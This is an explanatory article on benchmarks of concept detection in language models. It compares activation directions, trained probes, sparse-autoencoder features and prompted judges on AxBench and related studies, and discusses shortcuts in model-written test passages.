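# Benchmarks of concept detection in language models: activation directions, trained probes and sparse features against prompting

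## What is compared when concept detection is benchmarked?

Concept detection is the task of deciding whether a named concept, such as violence, deception or the Golden Gate Bridge, is present in a passage of text. One can ask a language model whether the concept is present, or examine the numbers the model computes internally while it processes the passage. The choice matters to companies that run chatbots, because they screen large volumes of text for harmful content and the two methods differ greatly in cost. It also matters to researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, because someone who claims to have located a concept inside a model should at least be able to tell when the concept is there. A benchmark of concept detection gives every method the same labelled passages and measures how well each one separates the passages that contain the concept from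 those that do not.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers, and the larger Gemma 2 9B has 42. Each layer produces one vector per token, called the token's activation at that layer, so a passage of 100 tokens produces 2,600 activations in the smaller model. An activation typically has several thousand entries and reflects only the token itself and the tokens before it (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, 2026). Early layers tend to capture low-level features of the text, while middle and late layers tend to capture more abstract ones.

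Most methods for finding a concept in these vectors rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. A direction is itself a vector, w, with as many entries as the activation h. The token's score is the dot product of the two:

h·w = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … 

Suppose activations had only three entries and the direction for "violence" were (0.6, 0, 0.8). A token with activation (2, 5, 1) would score 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2.0, and a token with activation (−1, 5, 0.5) would score −0.6 + 0 + 0.4 = −0.2. The large middle entry doesn't affect either score because the direction's middle entry is 0. When the direction w has length one, as it does here, the score measures how far the activation extends along it.

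Labels usually apply to whole passages, so a detector has to combine its token scores into one score per passage. This step is called pooling, and common choices are the mean and the maximum.

### The four contenders

The simplest way to obtain a direction is to subtract one average from another. Take the activations of all tokens in examples that contain the concept (h⁺, of which there are n₊) and in examples that do not (h⁻, of which there are n₋), and set

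w = (1/n₊) Σ h⁺ − (1/n₋) Σ h⁻, score = h·w.

This is the mean-difference direction. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the best-known benchmark in this area, calls it DiffMean and traces it to work on image generation from 2016. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used it to separate true statements from false ones. A yes-or-no verdict also requires a cutoff. Marks and Tegmark shift the data so that its overall mean is zero, then count any positive dot product with the direction as "true". *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) also puts the cutoff at zero. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies how models rank instructions, puts it halfway between the projected means of the two classes.

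A linear probe uses the same kind of score but finds w by trial and correction. It converts the dot product into a probability with the logistic function,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(h·w + b)),

where b is an optional constant, and training adjusts w to make the logistic loss as small as possible on average:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

Here y is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. A positive token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the probe gives it p = 0.9 and about 2.3 if the probe gives it p = 0.1, so confident mistakes dominate the training. In AxBench, every token gets the label of its passage, so the word "the" in a response about the Golden Gate Bridge counts as a positive example. The probe is therefore trained on many noisy labels.

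The mean-difference direction and the one found by logistic regression often differ, even when both come from the same labelled data. *How Language Models Choose Sides* reports an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.069 between the two across layers, where 1 would mean the same line and 0 a right angle. Both still separated the classes cleanly. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the directions differ when another feature varies in the data and its direction overlaps with the concept's. Logistic regression then tilts its direction to cancel the interference, whereas the mean difference still points from one class average to the other. Multiplying the mean difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix applies this correction. With unlimited data and the same covariance in both classes, the corrected direction coincides with the one from logistic regression.

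The third contender, a feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), comes from a network trained without any concept in mind. An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation into a long list of numbers that are nearly all zero, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released more than 400 of them for the Gemma 2 models, with between roughly 16,000 and one million features each. Their training objective adds the squared error of the reconstruction to a penalty on the number of active features. To use a single feature as a detector, one takes its row of the encoder, w_enc, its bias b_enc and its learned threshold θ, and computes

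z = h·w_enc + b_enc, score = z if z > θ, otherwise 0.

Apart from the threshold, an SAE feature's activation is again a dot product with a direction. Unlike the other directions, this one was found without specifying a concept in advance, so someone has to work out afterwards which of the thousands of features corresponds to the concept. AxBench does this using short feature descriptions from the public catalogue Neuronpedia, most of them written by language models.

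A prompted judge is a language model that is given the passage and a description of the concept and asked whether the concept is present. It uses no directions. Wu and colleagues ask for a brief explanation followed by a rating of 0 (absent), 1 (present, but minimal or awkward) or 2 (fully present). Tillman and Mossing (2025), in the OpenAI study *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, ask for "Yes" or "No" and take the difference between the model's raw scores for the two words. Hazenoot and colleagues also ask a yes-or-no question, but compute P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). This gives a graded score between 0 and 1, which can distinguish a "Yes" with high probability from one that is only slightly more likely than "No".

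Some benchmarks also include unsupervised directions based on principal component analysis, which finds the line along which data vary most. In AxBench, one variant applies this analysis to activations from positive examples, and another, linear artificial tomography (LAT), applies it to differences between randomly paired activations. Neither variant determines which end of the line indicates that the concept is present, so Tillman and Mossing choose the sign for LAT that works better on their labelled training data.

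### What each contender needs

| Contender | Preparation | Access to activations | Added work per passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference direction | Labelled examples, two averages | Yes | One dot product per token |
| Linear probe | Labelled examples, a short training run | Yes | One dot product per token |
| SAE feature | A trained dictionary and a way to pick the feature | Yes | One dot product and a threshold per token |
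| Prompted judge | A written definition of the concept | No | A further run of a language model |

The cost of labelled examples depends on who produces them. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write theirs, and the 144 training examples for one concept cost about $0.008. Hazenoot and colleagues used sentences from company reports and news articles that three expert annotators had labelled, going through 2,000 sentences for each of three concepts. Subtle or contested concepts may require this kind of expert labelling.

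An SAE requires most of its computation up front, during training. Lieberum and colleagues trained each of theirs on 4 to 16 billion tokens, stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, and used more than a fifth of the compute that went into training GPT-3. One SAE can then serve thousands of concepts, and anyone can download it. But a user who wants to detect a single concept in a model with no published SAE would first have to train one.

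How much computation a probe saves at run time depends on whether the model is already processing the text. If a company monitors its own chatbot, the activations already exist, and a probe adds a few thousand multiplications per token to a computation that involves billions. Tillman and Mossing describe probing as potentially "free" in this setting. If the text comes from elsewhere, the probe saves less computation, because a model must first process the text to produce the activations. Hazenoot and colleagues worked with such text, and report that their probe experiments took a median of 43 minutes per model and concept on three to five consumer graphics cards.

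A judge always needs additional computation. Wu and colleagues paid $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. At those prices, a verdict that takes 350 tokens of passage and instructions and 100 tokens of explanation and rating costs about a hundredth of a cent. That is trivial for an experiment but comes to about $110,000 for a billion passages. Asking for only "Yes" or "No" eliminates most of the output. Screening for several concepts at once can also take less computation per concept. As Tillman and Mossing point out, if the question comes after the passage, the model can process the passage once and reuse that work for every question. However, the judge needs no training examples, and a judge that states its rating in words also works with models whose developers keep the weights and activations private.

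### How benchmarks score a detector

Each method gives every passage a score and flags the passages that score above a chosen threshold. Recall is the share of positive passages (those with the concept) that are flagged, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of negative passages (those without it) that are flagged. Suppose three positive passages score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three negative passages score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 flags two of the positives and one of the negatives, so recall is 0.67 and the FPR is 0.33. Raising the threshold to 0.65 reduces the FPR to 0 without changing recall. Lowering it to 0.35 instead raises recall to 1, with the FPR still at 0.33.

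The threshold has to be chosen on data other than the test passages. Hazenoot and colleagues chose theirs on 500 validation sentences and applied it unchanged to 500 test sentences. When they picked the best threshold on the test sentences instead, the accuracy of the concept directions rose by 0.013 on average and by as much as 0.038. This spurious gain is large enough to reverse a close ranking.

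AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the FPR as the threshold falls, and the area under it equals the probability that a random positive passage scores above a random negative one. The example has 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of one positive and one negative. The positives at 0.9 and 0.7 score above all three negatives, so six pairs are in the right order. The positive at 0.4 scores above the negatives at 0.3 and 0.2 but below the one at 0.6, which adds two more. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing would average 0.5.

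AUROC counts a tie as half a correctly ordered pair, which matters for detectors with coarse scores. If a judge rates three positive passages 2, 2 and 1 and three negative passages 1, 0 and 0, eight of the nine pairs are in the right order and one is tied, so the AUROC is 8.5/9, or 0.94. An SAE feature also produces a tie when it stays below its threshold on both a positive and a negative passage.

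AUROC depends only on the order of each method's scores, so it can compare methods that score on different scales, such as dot products, ratings and probabilities. It also includes performance at thresholds that would flag far too much harmless text to be usable.

### Why researchers wanted a shared benchmark

Much of the work on concept directions concerns steering as well as detection. To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of w to its activations while it writes, then check whether the concept appears in its output. The best direction for detecting a concept is not always the best for steering. In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026), Drechsel and Herbold found that, over 15 tasks and ten models, directions built from activations were best at detecting concepts, while directions built from gradients, which measure how a small internal change would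 alter the model's prediction, were best at changing behaviour.

Earlier evaluations of either ability tended to be small, and each used its own data. Marks and Tegmark compared three kinds of probe on one concept, truth, in one family of models. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, complained that researchers had mostly supported their steering methods with subjective demonstrations, and called for standardised comparisons and proper baselines. Their test covered two methods on one model, with three sets of 50 prompts. Such results are hard to combine. If one team reports 95% accuracy for a probe on true and false statements about cities, and another reports 85% for an SAE feature on film reviews, the difference could come from the method, the model, the concept or the difficulty of the examples.

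Tillman and Mossing describe earlier comparisons of SAE-based and ordinary probes as mixed, with one study finding a minor improvement and others finding little or no benefit in many settings. Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare a dozen detection methods, including the prompted judge, on the same 500 concepts per test setting. SAE-Probes is another shared benchmark, made up of 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses it to test newer methods for learning features without labels, and scores them by AUROC.

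## How does AxBench test detection, and which methods came first?

Wu and colleagues released AxBench in January 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) later that year. The benchmark starts from a list of concepts described in ordinary language. A language model then writes passages for each one, so other researchers can add their own concepts. The published version has four settings, each with 500 concepts: layers 10 and 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, and layers 20 and 31 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B.

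Wu and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the Golden Gate Bridge, but most of the concepts in AxBench are more mundane. They come from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope SAE features and include "references to rental services and associated equipment" and "terms related to root in mathematical contexts".

### From a concept to a set of passages

GPT-4o mini first assigns the concept to one of three genres, which are text, code and mathematics. The Golden Gate Bridge would go under text, which accounts for 63% to 72% of the concepts, depending on the setting. Each genre has a pool of instructions from existing datasets, with 1,000 for training and another 1,000 for testing. One instruction in the text pool is a question about why some people choose private schools over public ones.

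To make a positive example, GPT-4o mini answers an instruction from the concept's genre and works the concept into the answer. Under its prompt, the model should avoid copying words from the concept's description and may sacrifice some coherence. For the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, an answer about private schools might mention a class trip across the red suspension bridge in San Francisco. The passage is the instruction and the answer together. Answers average about 100 tokens in the training data and 90 in the test data.

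The ordinary negatives are answers that the Gemma model under study gives when nobody has mentioned a concept to it. Their instructions come from all three genres, with 70% from text and 15% each from code and mathematics. To save money, Wu and colleagues reuse the same negatives for every concept. The training data for one setting contain 36,216 examples, made up of 72 positives for each of the 500 concepts and a shared pool of 216 negatives. Each concept's training set has 72 positives and 72 negatives. A direction for the Golden Gate Bridge comes from comparing GPT-4o mini's answers about the bridge with Gemma's answers about other things, such as how much money is left in John's piggy bank. The two groups differ in author as well as subject, which could make them easier to tell apart.

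Unlike the training set, the test set includes hard negatives. GPT-4o mini lists up to ten common words related to the concept, looks for an unrelated second meaning of each word, and checks that this meaning does not overlap with the concept. For the Golden Gate Bridge, the word could be "bridge" and the second meaning the card game. GPT-4o mini then writes an answer that uses the word in its second meaning and avoids the original concept. A detector that reacts only to the word "bridge" will give this answer a high score.

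Hard negatives make up a small part of the test. For layer 20 of the smaller model, the test data contain 38,037 passages. Each concept has 36 positives and 36 ordinary negatives, which leaves about 2,000 hard negatives, or four per concept. About nine in ten negatives are therefore unrelated to the concept. A detector can reach a high AUROC mostly by separating passages about a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from passages on unrelated subjects.

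Wu and colleagues write in their methods section that they pool by taking the maximum, but in their results section that they take the mean. They calculate an AUROC for each concept and average it over the 500 concepts. They chose training settings, such as the learning rate, using ten of those 500 concepts.

### The detection results

AxBench tests several methods besides mean-difference directions, probes, SAE features, prompted judges and the two unsupervised directions. Bag of words is a logistic regression on how often each word occurs in the passage, and uses no language model. A supervised steering vector (SSV) is trained so that adding it to the model's activations makes the positive answers more likely. AxBench then uses it like any other direction to score tokens. Two gradient methods train a classifier on the model's last layer and measure how sensitive the classifier's output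 is to each token's activation.

AxBench tests SAE features as detectors in two ways. The first uses the feature whose description supplied the concept. For the second, called SAE-A, Wu and colleagues calculate the AUROC of every feature on the concept's 144 training examples and keep the feature with the highest score.

| Method | AUROC, averaged over the four settings |
|---|---|
| Mean-difference direction (DiffMean) | 0.942 |
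| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 |
| Prompted judge | 0.929 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples (SAE-A) | 0.917 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 |
| Supervised steering vector (SSV) | 0.912 |
| Linear artificial tomography (LAT) | 0.712 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 0.652 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 |
| Input × gradient | 0.246 |

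With 36 positives and about 40 negatives, a typical concept has about 1,440 pairs of one positive and one negative. The mean-difference direction came first with an AUROC of 0.942, which means it puts about 84 of those pairs in the wrong order. The prompted judge came fourth and gets about 102 wrong, 18 more than the mean-difference direction. The SAE feature chosen by its description gets about 440 wrong.

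Wu and colleagues compared the methods with paired t-tests, which take the difference in AUROC between two methods on each concept and check whether the average difference is too large to be explained by chance variation between concepts. They found no significant difference at the 5% level between any two of the mean-difference direction, the probe and ReFT-r1, so the three share first place. They describe the prompted judge, SAE-A and SSV as close behind, and as significantly better than the remaining methods. This can hardly be true of bag of words, which has a slightly higher average than SSV. The clearest gap in the table is the 0.2 drop in AUROC after SSV.

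The judge, GPT-4o mini, placed fourth, which is respectable given that it had no training examples and only three possible ratings to choose from. It also wrote the positive passages. Bag of words finished only 0.028 behind the winner, so it is unclear how much understanding the test passages require.

The low score of the SAE feature chosen by its description is more surprising, because the concepts came from SAE features, so the matching feature was already known. Choosing a feature with labelled examples instead raised the average from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionaries often contained a much better detector than the feature whose description matched. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor result at least partly to the quality of the descriptions.

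The two gradient methods did worse than random guessing. Reversing the scores of input × gradient would have produced an AUROC of 0.754, higher than LAT's. Both methods add up gradients without regard to sign, so they measure how much a token affects the classifier's output, and a token can score high because it leads the classifier to predict that the concept is absent.

Half the passages in a balanced test contain the concept, far more than in ordinary text. Wu and colleagues therefore ran a second test with 3,600 more passages that lacked the concept, so only about 1% contained it. They scored it by F1, which combines recall with the share of flagged passages that contain the concept. The methods ranked in much the same order, although LAT and PCA did much worse.

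### ReFT-r1

Rank-1 representation finetuning, or ReFT-r1, is a method that Wu and colleagues introduced together with the benchmark. Like the mean difference and the probe, it produces one direction w of length one for each concept. Unlike them, it trains that direction for detection and steering at the same time. The score of token i is its dot product with w, with negative values set to zero:

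aᵢ = max(0, hᵢ·w).

During training, the k highest token scores in the passage are averaged, and this average, m, determines how strongly to push every activation in the direction of w:

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + m·w.

Suppose a passage of five tokens has scores of 0, 0.4, 5, 3 and 0.1, and k is 2. Then m is 4, and each of the five activations moves by 4w. The model predicts the answer in the training example from these altered activations, and training adjusts w to minimise

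loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | earlier tokens, altered activations) + λ Σ aᵢ,

where yₜ is the answer's token at position t, and the second sum covers only the tokens outside the top k. In the example, that sum is 0.4 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.5.

The first term trains the two abilities together. If an answer is about the Golden Gate Bridge, pushing the model towards that concept makes the answer's words easier to predict, so training favours a direction that both gives the answer high scores and moves the model towards the concept. The same push makes the words of an unrelated answer harder to predict, so training favours scores near zero there. The second term, weighted by the constant λ, discourages moderate scores spread across every token.

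ReFT-r1 had the highest AUROC in three of the four settings, with 0.952, 0.965 and 0.966. It shares first place overall only because its AUROC fell to 0.869 in the fourth, layer 31 of the larger model.

Wu and colleagues also tried producing ReFT-r1 directions without any passages about the concept. They trained directions for about 16,000 concepts, then finetuned Gemma 2 2B to predict a direction from the concept's description, leaving out the 500 test concepts. At layer 20 of the smaller model, the predicted directions reached an AUROC of 0.945, compared with 0.965 for directions trained on passages. At layer 20 of the larger model, they reached 0.965, compared with 0.966. Both results beat the prompted judge, which also receives only a description. But the concept list contains many similar concepts, so the method could do worse on descriptions unlike those in the list. For example, Wu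 and colleagues found a cluster about code errors that includes "error messages related to system calls and file operations" and "references to errors and warnings, especially related to file or access issues".

Directions also transferred between the two models. Wu and colleagues fitted one linear map that converts directions from one model's activation space to the other's, again without using the test concepts. Directions mapped from the larger model to the smaller one scored 0.954. Those mapped from the smaller model to the larger one scored 0.974, slightly above the 0.966 of directions trained in the larger model itself.

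Training for steering alone can make detection worse. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) introduced RePS, which trains steering vectors on preferences between answers. RePS steered better than ReFT-r1, but vectors trained to predict text, as in ReFT-r1, were better at detecting concepts.

### How the order changes for steering

In AxBench's steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while each method is used to bring in a concept. GPT-4o mini rates each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a 0 on any of them gives 0 overall. Telling the model to include the concept works best, with an average of 0.894. ReFT-r1 scores 0.543, the mean-difference direction 0.239 and the SAE feature chosen by its description 0.165. SAE-A scores 0.157, slightly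 below the SAE feature, which it clearly outperformed at detection. The probe, a joint winner at detection, scores 0.098 and beats only SSV. Good detection therefore does not imply good control. A probe needs only a direction along which the two classes differ, and adding that direction to the activations need not change what the model writes. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, trained a constant shift for each layer directly on examples of the desired behaviour. They report an AxBench steering score of 0.87 on Gemma 2 2B, against 0.21 for a mean-difference method. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAxBench*, tested ten methods on four models and six concepts with many possible values, such as animals and days of the week, and none consistently outperformed prompting.

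### Later entrants

Stanford NLP, which hosts AxBench, keeps a public leaderboard for each test, and Wu and colleagues invite others to submit results through the project's code repository. In April 2026 the detection leaderboard still listed only the twelve original methods, with their original scores. The steering leaderboard had gained four entries. One of them, *HyperSteer* (2025), uses a network to generate steering vectors and scored 0.917, against 0.894 for prompting. But its average covers only two of the four settings, and prompting averages 0.903 on those two, so its lead on the same settings is slightly smaller. Another entry comes from *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), which nearly tripled the steering score of SAE features by filtering them by their effect on the model's output.

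New detection results have appeared in separate papers instead. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested an alternative to SAEs on all 500 concepts for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. Exemplar Partitioning goes through a large body of text and adds each activation to the most similar existing group, or starts a new group if none is close enough. Rumbelow then picks one group per concept using the 144 training examples, as SAE-A picks a feature. A passage's score is the highest cosine similarity between any of its token activations and the group's average.

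The best version reached an AUROC of 0.937. In the same setting, SAE-A scored 0.911, the mean-difference direction and the probe both scored 0.946, and ReFT-r1 scored 0.965. The best version had 5,796 groups to choose from, compared with 16,384 SAE features, and was built from roughly a thousandth as much text. Rumbelow tried five levels of coarseness and reported the one that did best on the test passages as the winner, so 0.937 is probably slightly too high. The lead over SAE-A does not depend on picking the best version, since four of the five beat SAE-A when group averages served as the detectors. Only the best version beat bag of words, which scored 0.931.

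In *Retrieval is Enough* (July 2026), Balasubramanian and Feizi asked whether SAEs and other tools that take a lot of computation to train reveal more than a search of stored activations would. Their system, HARP, is an agent in which a language model, GPT-4o mini, calls tools and uses the results to choose its next step. It can search a database of 26 million activations stored with their surrounding text, run sentences it writes through Gemma, and average or subtract the resulting vectors.

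To detect a named concept, the HARP agent writes 25 minimal-pair sentences, which are closely matched except that some contain the concept and others do not. For the Golden Gate Bridge, it might write one sentence about a walk across that bridge and another about a walk across the Brooklyn Bridge. HARP computes a mean-difference direction from these sentences instead of from AxBench's training set. A passage's score is that of its highest-scoring token.

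Balasubramanian and Feizi compared it with an activation oracle, a version of Gemma 2 9B finetuned to answer questions about activations inserted into its input. They gave the oracle the average activation of each answer and asked whether the text involved the concept. The oracle's score was the difference between the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The oracle resembles a prompted judge, but it receives an activation instead of the passage.

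The comparison used ten AxBench concepts at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, with 768 test passages in all.

| Method | AUROC, all negatives | AUROC, hard negatives only |
|---|---|---|
| HARP | 0.892 | 0.856 |
| Activation oracle | 0.877 | 0.756 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.704 | 0.693 |

HARP's advantage over the oracle comes almost entirely from the hard negatives. These make up 48 of the 408 negatives, so the two columns imply an AUROC on ordinary negatives of about 0.90 for HARP and 0.89 for the oracle. Balasubramanian and Feizi suggest that the oracle relies partly on surface cues, which hard negatives are meant to neutralise. This explanation would fit HARP's use of closely matched sentences, which should cancel out much of what the positive and negative examples share. But each concept has only two to eight hard negatives, so a few passages could change the result a lot. The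 oracle also used a single average over the whole answer, while HARP used the one token that best matched the concept.

Balasubramanian and Feizi did not run a probe or a mean-difference direction trained on AxBench's own examples. In the original results for the same layer, with all 500 concepts, the probe scored 0.942, the mean-difference direction 0.921 and the prompted judge 0.943, all above HARP's 0.892. These scores are only roughly comparable with HARP's, and the ten concepts may have been somewhat easier than average, since the SAE feature scored 0.704 on them and 0.659 on the full set. Still, HARP came within about 0.05 of the trained probe without using any of the benchmark's labelled passages.

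## Do model-written test passages make detection look too easy?

On AxBench, a bag-of-words classifier, which only counts words that occur in its training passages, came within 0.03 of the best activation method's AUROC. In one of the four settings, layer 20 of the smaller model, it scored higher than the prompted judge (0.931 against 0.921). Wu and colleagues attribute its success to statistical biases in text that language models generate. The other detectors could rely on the same biases, in which case their scores overstate how well they recognise concepts.

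The choice of concepts probably also helps word counts score well. Wu and colleagues note that Neuronpedia's descriptions tend to focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract ideas. Looking for particular words is a good way to detect a concept such as "terms related to root in mathematical contexts", so a high score for word counts doesn't prove that the passages are flawed.

### Shortcuts in the AxBench passages

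GPT-4o mini wrote the positives and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, so a detector can raise its score by telling the two models' writing apart. Formatting is one likely clue. The prompt for the positives asks for plain text, whereas Gemma received only the instruction. Several samples of Gemma's output in the paper's appendix contain headings, bold type and bulleted lists, marked with asterisks and number signs. The bag-of-words classifier splits text at spaces, so it counts the asterisk in front of a bullet point as a word and could learn to treat it as evidence that the Golden Gate Bridge is absent.

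Length can also reveal which model wrote a passage. In *OpenTuringBench* (2025), a benchmark for recognising machine-generated text, texts by Gemma average 342 words (standard deviation 53), and texts by Mistral, another open model, average 485 (standard deviation 84). If each model's text lengths follow a bell curve, word count alone would separate the two models with an AUROC of about 0.93. AxBench uses a different pair of models and shorter passages, so the difference in length could be smaller there.

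Genre is another possible shortcut. A concept's positives all belong to one genre, while 70% of the ordinary negatives are text and 15% are mathematics. A detector for a mathematical concept that recognised only mathematics would score the positives above 85% of the ordinary negatives and level with the rest, for an AUROC of 0.925. For a concept in the text genre, recognising only text would give 0.65. Averaged over AxBench's mix of concepts, a detector that recognised only genre would score about 0.74 against ordinary negatives.

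The positive passages may also mention their concepts too plainly. A detector can probably spot a red suspension bridge more easily when an answer about private schools suddenly turns to it than when a travel diary mentions it in passing.

All of this is inferred from the design, as Wu and colleagues did not measure how much author, genre or emphasis contributes to the scores. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested similar shortcuts directly, but for a different task. They trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts, taking each class from a different public dataset, as earlier studies had done. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but classifiers based on counts of words and short word sequences were also 84% to 100% accurate, and mostly above 95%. The probes recognised at most 31% of the harmful prompts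 from one new dataset and at most 43% of those from another.

They then had GPT-4o make the harmful prompts harmless while keeping their grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these prompts as harmful. After GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes also classified as harmful 40% to 80% of harmless questions that used alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

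These figures all depend on a fixed cutoff. The probes may still have scored the bomb question higher than the bread question, which AUROC would have shown but accuracy does not. Even so, the recovery after paraphrasing is strong evidence that the probes had learned the phrasing typical of one dataset.

### When the label records an instruction

Wu and colleagues label a passage positive because they told GPT-4o mini to include the concept, but they don't describe checking whether it did. The negative labels may also be wrong, because every concept shares the same negatives and some concepts are very broad. AxBench's concepts include "biographical information about a person" and "statements about the nature and condition of entities". At least one of the 36 chatbot answers used as negatives very likely contains a statement about the nature or condition of something.

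A detector that correctly finds such a concept in a negative passage loses points. If one in ten negatives really contained the concept, and a perfect detector gave them the same scores as the positives, its AUROC would be 0.95. Such mislabelling probably lowers the prompted judge's score most, because it applies the description as written. A trained detector learns whatever distinguishes the two labelled groups, even if that isn't quite the concept. The judge scored only 0.013 below the mean-difference direction, so a modest number of wrong labels could account for the difference.

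### What hard negatives repair

Hard negatives address two of the shortcuts. They are written by the same model as the positives and often contain the same telltale word, such as "bridge", so recognising the model's writing or the word is not enough to tell the two apart.

But with only about four hard negatives per concept, a detector could score all of them above every positive and still reach an AUROC of 0.90, provided it ordered every other pair correctly. The activation oracle's average, for example, hides a much lower score on hard negatives alone. Some concepts may have no hard negatives at all, because GPT-4o mini is instructed to return no related words if the concept is very broad or a specific technical term. And since AxBench uses hard negatives only in the test set, detectors aren't trained to ignore the author or an ambiguous word.

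### Why researchers generate passages anyway

Generated passages are cheap. Wu and colleagues released a larger training set of about 1.1 million passages for some 16,000 concepts, which would have cost less than $70 at AxBench's price per passage. Paying experts to label text for that many concepts would be prohibitively expensive.

For many concepts there is also little natural text to label. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) points out that labelled conversations are scarce for the concepts people most want to monitor.

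Generating passages also lets researchers control what differs between the classes. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write both classes for the concepts of ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. Both passages in a pair imitate the structure of the same one to three sentences from an old book. In one pair for ambition, Jake confidently announces that he aims to reach a million followers, and Sarah posts with certainty that she needs the followers to see something. A detector should therefore not be able to tell the classes apart by author or sentence structure.

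The vocabulary of a passage can still make detection easy. Abdelwahab and colleagues averaged the vectors that Llama 3 8B assigns to tokens before its first layer, which don't yet reflect any context. This average contains little more information than a bag of words, but a probe trained on it detected ambition with 87% accuracy, compared with about 92% for probes on the last token in later layers.

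Generated passages can also be repetitive. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) used a model to write extra examples of spam and reports that, on inspection, some were highly similar. If near-copies end up in both the training and test sets, a detector can score well by recognising passages that closely match its training examples.

### Comparisons with natural text

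In Hazenoot and colleagues' study of company reports and news, word counts did not fall further behind on this human-written text, which suggests that artificial text is not the main reason for the bag-of-words result. The study's word-count method was TF-IDF, which gives more weight to rare words, followed by logistic regression.

| Test passages | Word counts, AUROC | Best activation method, AUROC | Difference |
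|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench, model-written | 0.914 | 0.942 | 0.028 |
| Environmental topics, human-written | 0.954 | 0.985 | 0.031 |
| Social topics, human-written | 0.943 | 0.976 | 0.033 |
| Corporate governance, human-written | 0.894 | 0.913 | 0.019 |

Keywords may have helped word counting. For each concept, 500 of the 2,000 sentences were picked by searching for words associated with it, although some matches were false, such as "green" in a sentence about a traffic light. The results also differ somewhat when measured by accuracy instead of AUROC. On environmental topics, the best probe was 95.1% accurate and word counting was 88.3% accurate. Even so, word counting can work well on natural text, at least when the training and test sentences come from the same source.

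Word-count classifiers do much worse when the test passages come from a different source than the training passages. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained detectors to recognise conversations that could lead to significant harm, using about 8,000 passages written by GPT-4o. They tested the detectors on six other datasets, five of which consist of natural text. The probe on Llama 3.3 70B averaged an AUROC of 0.916, far ahead of a classifier trained on the same data using TF-IDF (weighted word counts).

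This looks like the opposite of what Wang and colleagues found when they changed datasets. The training data may explain the difference. McKenzie and colleagues had the same model write both classes in matched pairs, and varied language, length, tone and style, while Wang and colleagues followed the common practice of taking each class from a different dataset. The metric could also explain it, since an AUROC of 0.916 is compatible with poor accuracy at a cutoff chosen on other data. Neither team ran an experiment to separate the two explanations.

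The source of the training data can also affect which method scores higher. With only synthetic training data, the probe scored below a prompted judge that used the same Llama model. It scored above the judge once McKenzie and colleagues added training examples from the datasets they tested it on. Tillman and Mossing had found that some probes beat prompting. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to those probes having learned from real data that resembled the test data more closely, and partly to their own more carefully optimised prompts.

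Checkervarty makes the most direct comparison between generated and real passages. The study covers three concepts, each with four to six kinds of conversation, such as medical notes and chatbot dialogues. Checkervarty trained probes on one kind and tested them on the others, first using only generated passages and then only real ones.

| Concept | Generated passages, median AUROC | Real passages, median AUROC |
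|---|---|---|
| The situation is high-stakes | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| The reply could harm a person | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| The reply follows the instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

All three concepts looked considerably easier to recognise in an unfamiliar kind of conversation when the passages were generated rather than real. For two of the concepts, the real datasets were smaller than the generated ones, which could explain part of the gap. Dataset size can't explain the gap for high-stakes situations, where each kind of conversation had at least 274 real examples and only about 150 generated ones. The passages called real here came from the same sources as the study's test data, and some of those sources contain model-written text. A comparison with purely human writing might show a different gap.

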